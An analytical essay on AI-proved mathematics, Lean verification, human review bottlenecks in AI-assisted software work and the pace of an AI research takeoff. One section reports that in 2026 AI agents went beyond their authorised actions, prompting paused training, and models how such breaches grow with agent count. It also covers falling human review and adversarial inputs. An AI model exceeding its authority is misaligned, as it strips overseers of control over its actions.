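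In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. It had the same difficulty in February with ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, when *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) noted that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review.

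The most famous case is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A news agency report, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicted that checking it could take months or years. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one independent checker took about 3 minutes and another took 28.

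People still had some checking to do, though it was much less work than reading 17 million lines. Lean can accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, or one that assumes what it should prove. Reviewers checked that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

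Other recent results have been checked less thoroughly. The table combines the reports above with Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) and shows the status as of late November.

| Result | Found by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Certified in Lean |
| Ten older open problems | OpenAI's model | Complete Lean proofs released |
| A proof that multiplying very large matrices takes fewer steps than anyone had shown before | OpenAI's model | Independent mathematicians have written up and extended the argument |
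| Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids | OpenAI's model | Appears correct, but experts have not fully vetted it |
| Six papers on number theory, cryptography and other fields | Google's agents | No outside expert has checked any of them |

Even certification doesn't bring understanding or official recognition. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians are struggling to keep up with new claims. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of another conjecture five hours apart. So even in mathematics, human attention becomes scarce wherever a program can't do the checking.

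### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI's persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas to achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics. He points out that mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling a long list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want recipes that train better models, and they can measure whether a recipe works. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

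Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. An AI that only answers well-posed questions could therefore still produce a lot of progress, as long as somebody keeps posing them.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that choosing a measure that AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. The main one is held-out loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Others include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that advances in learning methods tend to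 apply beyond the task they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

Patel is right that AI research has more objective tests than most sciences, and held-out loss is hard to fake if the model hasn't seen the text. But a small training run can make a useless idea look good, whereas Lean's kernel almost never accepts a bad proof. Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and a test passes all ten along with 5% of the others. About 60 ideas pass, and about 50 of them are worthless. A second, independent test with the same error rate leaves about 12, of which ten are good. Generating many ideas is therefore only valuable with accurate tests, which in AI research use a lot of computing power.

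No single number measures whether an agent will stay within its authority or cope with a messy job. A loop that optimises held-out loss could improve its models rapidly and still leave them weak in both respects. Patel expects general progress to remove these weaknesses. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that it removes some, but reliability on Princeton's open-ended tasks has improved much less consistently.

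Human checking would also limit the speeds Patel expects. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he estimates that each automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If checking work took people a twentieth of the time that doing it would, they could check only 20 times their own output in total, however many automated researchers the company ran. His forecast therefore depends on automatic tests for nearly all of the work.

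### Judgement, experiments and physical work

Some good ideas fail the obvious test at first. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel recalls that Copernicus's model of the solar system, which used circular orbits, predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. A program that scored theories on their predictions would have rejected the better one, and astronomers took decades to find the elliptical orbits that made it work. In *The avalanche that hit math*, Patel treats AI research as a field with fast and reliable feedback, but a new learning method could have the same trouble if it does worse than a heavily refined old one until researchers have spent years on it.

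A research loop that follows benchmark scores could therefore miss an important new method and keep improving the existing one. This would limit the loop's eventual progress more than its initial speed, since Patel may well be right that existing ideas can still produce large gains. If judgement takes people 10 hours of every 100-hour project, automating the rest can't speed up research more than tenfold. If AI takes over enough of the judgement to cut those 10 hours to two, the limit rises to fiftyfold.

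Experiments add waiting time. Suppose the 100-hour project also needs a 30-hour training run that nobody can shorten. People alone need 130 hours, and people with AI need 44.5 even without checking its work, so the speed-up drops from 6.9 to 2.9. A perfectly robust AI would face this delay too, so the delay isn't evidence for the robustness objection, but brittleness makes it longer. If the AI's mistakes spoil half the runs, the average project takes 74.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.7. Short trial runs can catch many of these mistakes, but not the ones that appear only at full scale.

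Physical work is slower still, because a robot can't restore a broken machine from a backup. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

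A feedback loop in which AI improves AI software doesn't need robots as long as it runs on existing chips. Brittleness would therefore slow the spread of AI through factories, hospitals and building sites much more than it would slow AI research. Capability could then rise very fast while world output grew at an ordinary rate.

### What one company did about review

The calculation assumes that people will keep checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a company can also respond to the bottleneck by checking less. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into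 the product.

The company reached the goal after ten months. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and they were also larger. The company attributed about 90% of them to AI. AI probably caused only part of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%.

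The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers covered most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

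He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This could mean that much of the old review was unnecessary. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, and bug fixes grew 2.6-fold while new features grew 2.1-fold. They could not tell whether those bugs were old or came from the new code. AI reviewers also tend to share the blind spots of AI programmers, so the 84% may be worth less than it looks.

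The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That fits the idea that AI struggles with messy, unfamiliar material, although the newer codebases also use more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

Public projects in AI research show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors who submit very large numbers of pull requests, the share of those requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*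 (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

These figures weaken the claim that human checking will slow a takeoff. A company in a race can reduce checking whenever it becomes the bottleneck, and may see no harm for months. The company would then keep most of the speed and accept more risk.

### From code to finished software

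Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and having something useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI that completes lines of code raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to the code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

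Much of this gain did not reach users. MIT Sloan's figures for the later stages are 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but total app downloads and use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that each is a very poor substitute for the other.

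An elasticity of 0.25 would be devastating for a fast takeoff if it applied to AI research. With equal weights on AI and human effort, output is

$$Y=\left(\frac{A^{-3}+H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If both start at 1 and human effort stays there, even infinite AI effort raises output by only 26%. The 180% rise in commits would raise it by 24%, not far from the 30% rise in releases.

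However, there are good reasons not to apply the number to AI progress. Downloads depend partly on how many apps people want, whereas a more efficient training method doesn't need downloads to work. The elasticity also comes from a period when people still did the planning, testing and releasing, and agents could take over some of those steps. And if METR is roughly right that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by 80%, a 26% ceiling can't apply there. Still, the study gives us reason not to assume that progress rises as much as code output.

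### When agents exceed their authority

Unreliability can also stop the loop altogether. In 2026, AI companies paused some of their training, and one shelved a planned model, after agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. Better checking of the agents' answers would not have prevented this, because the problem was how the agents behaved while producing those answers.

Such failures become more frequent as a company runs more agents. Suppose 30,000 agents, about the number on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, each take 1,000 actions a day. If one action in a billion is a serious breach, there will be about one breach a month, or one every three or four days with ten times as many agents. To keep breaches from becoming more frequent, the company must reduce the rate per action by the same factor as it increases the number of agents. This is a serious obstacle to a takeoff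 that relies on huge numbers of AI researchers, and I think sceptics should emphasize it more.

The effect on speed depends on how long the pauses last. If a company doubles its rate of progress but pauses for two months of the year, it still makes 20 months of progress at its old rate. It would have to stop for half the year to lose the whole gain, and its competitors might carry on. Noahpinion similarly argues that deliberately halving the rate of progress would only move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only long, industry-wide halts would prevent a takeoff, and the pauses so far have been much shorter and narrower.

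### Superhuman and brittle at once

AI can be far better than people at some things and useless at others. Patel says of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that this is nothing new, since computers surpassed people at memory and arithmetic long ago, and people responded by reserving the word "intelligence" for whatever machines still couldn't do. But AI research may now become one of the things machines do best. If it does, a takeoff could begin with systems that fail at ordinary office work.

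A takeoff with brittle systems would also have different dangers from one with robust systems. The usual worry is about a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. A brittle machine could instead cause harm by accident, or because somebody found an input that makes it fail, as researchers did with superhuman Go programs. If many companies and governments relied on the same few models, one such weakness could affect all of them at once. The people in charge might also trust the system too much by judging it on its successes in mathematics, which would be poor evidence of how it would behave in an emergency.

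AI-designed successors could inherit weaknesses that nobody tests for. People could safely accept an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, because the hypothesis is precisely stated and a program could check every step. Nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an AI to behave well in every situation, so people have to find its weaknesses by studying and testing it, which takes time. Go programs had been superhuman for about five years before researchers discovered how to beat them with a ring of stones. In a takeoff that lasted a year, developers might replace a system several times before anyone found a flaw like that.
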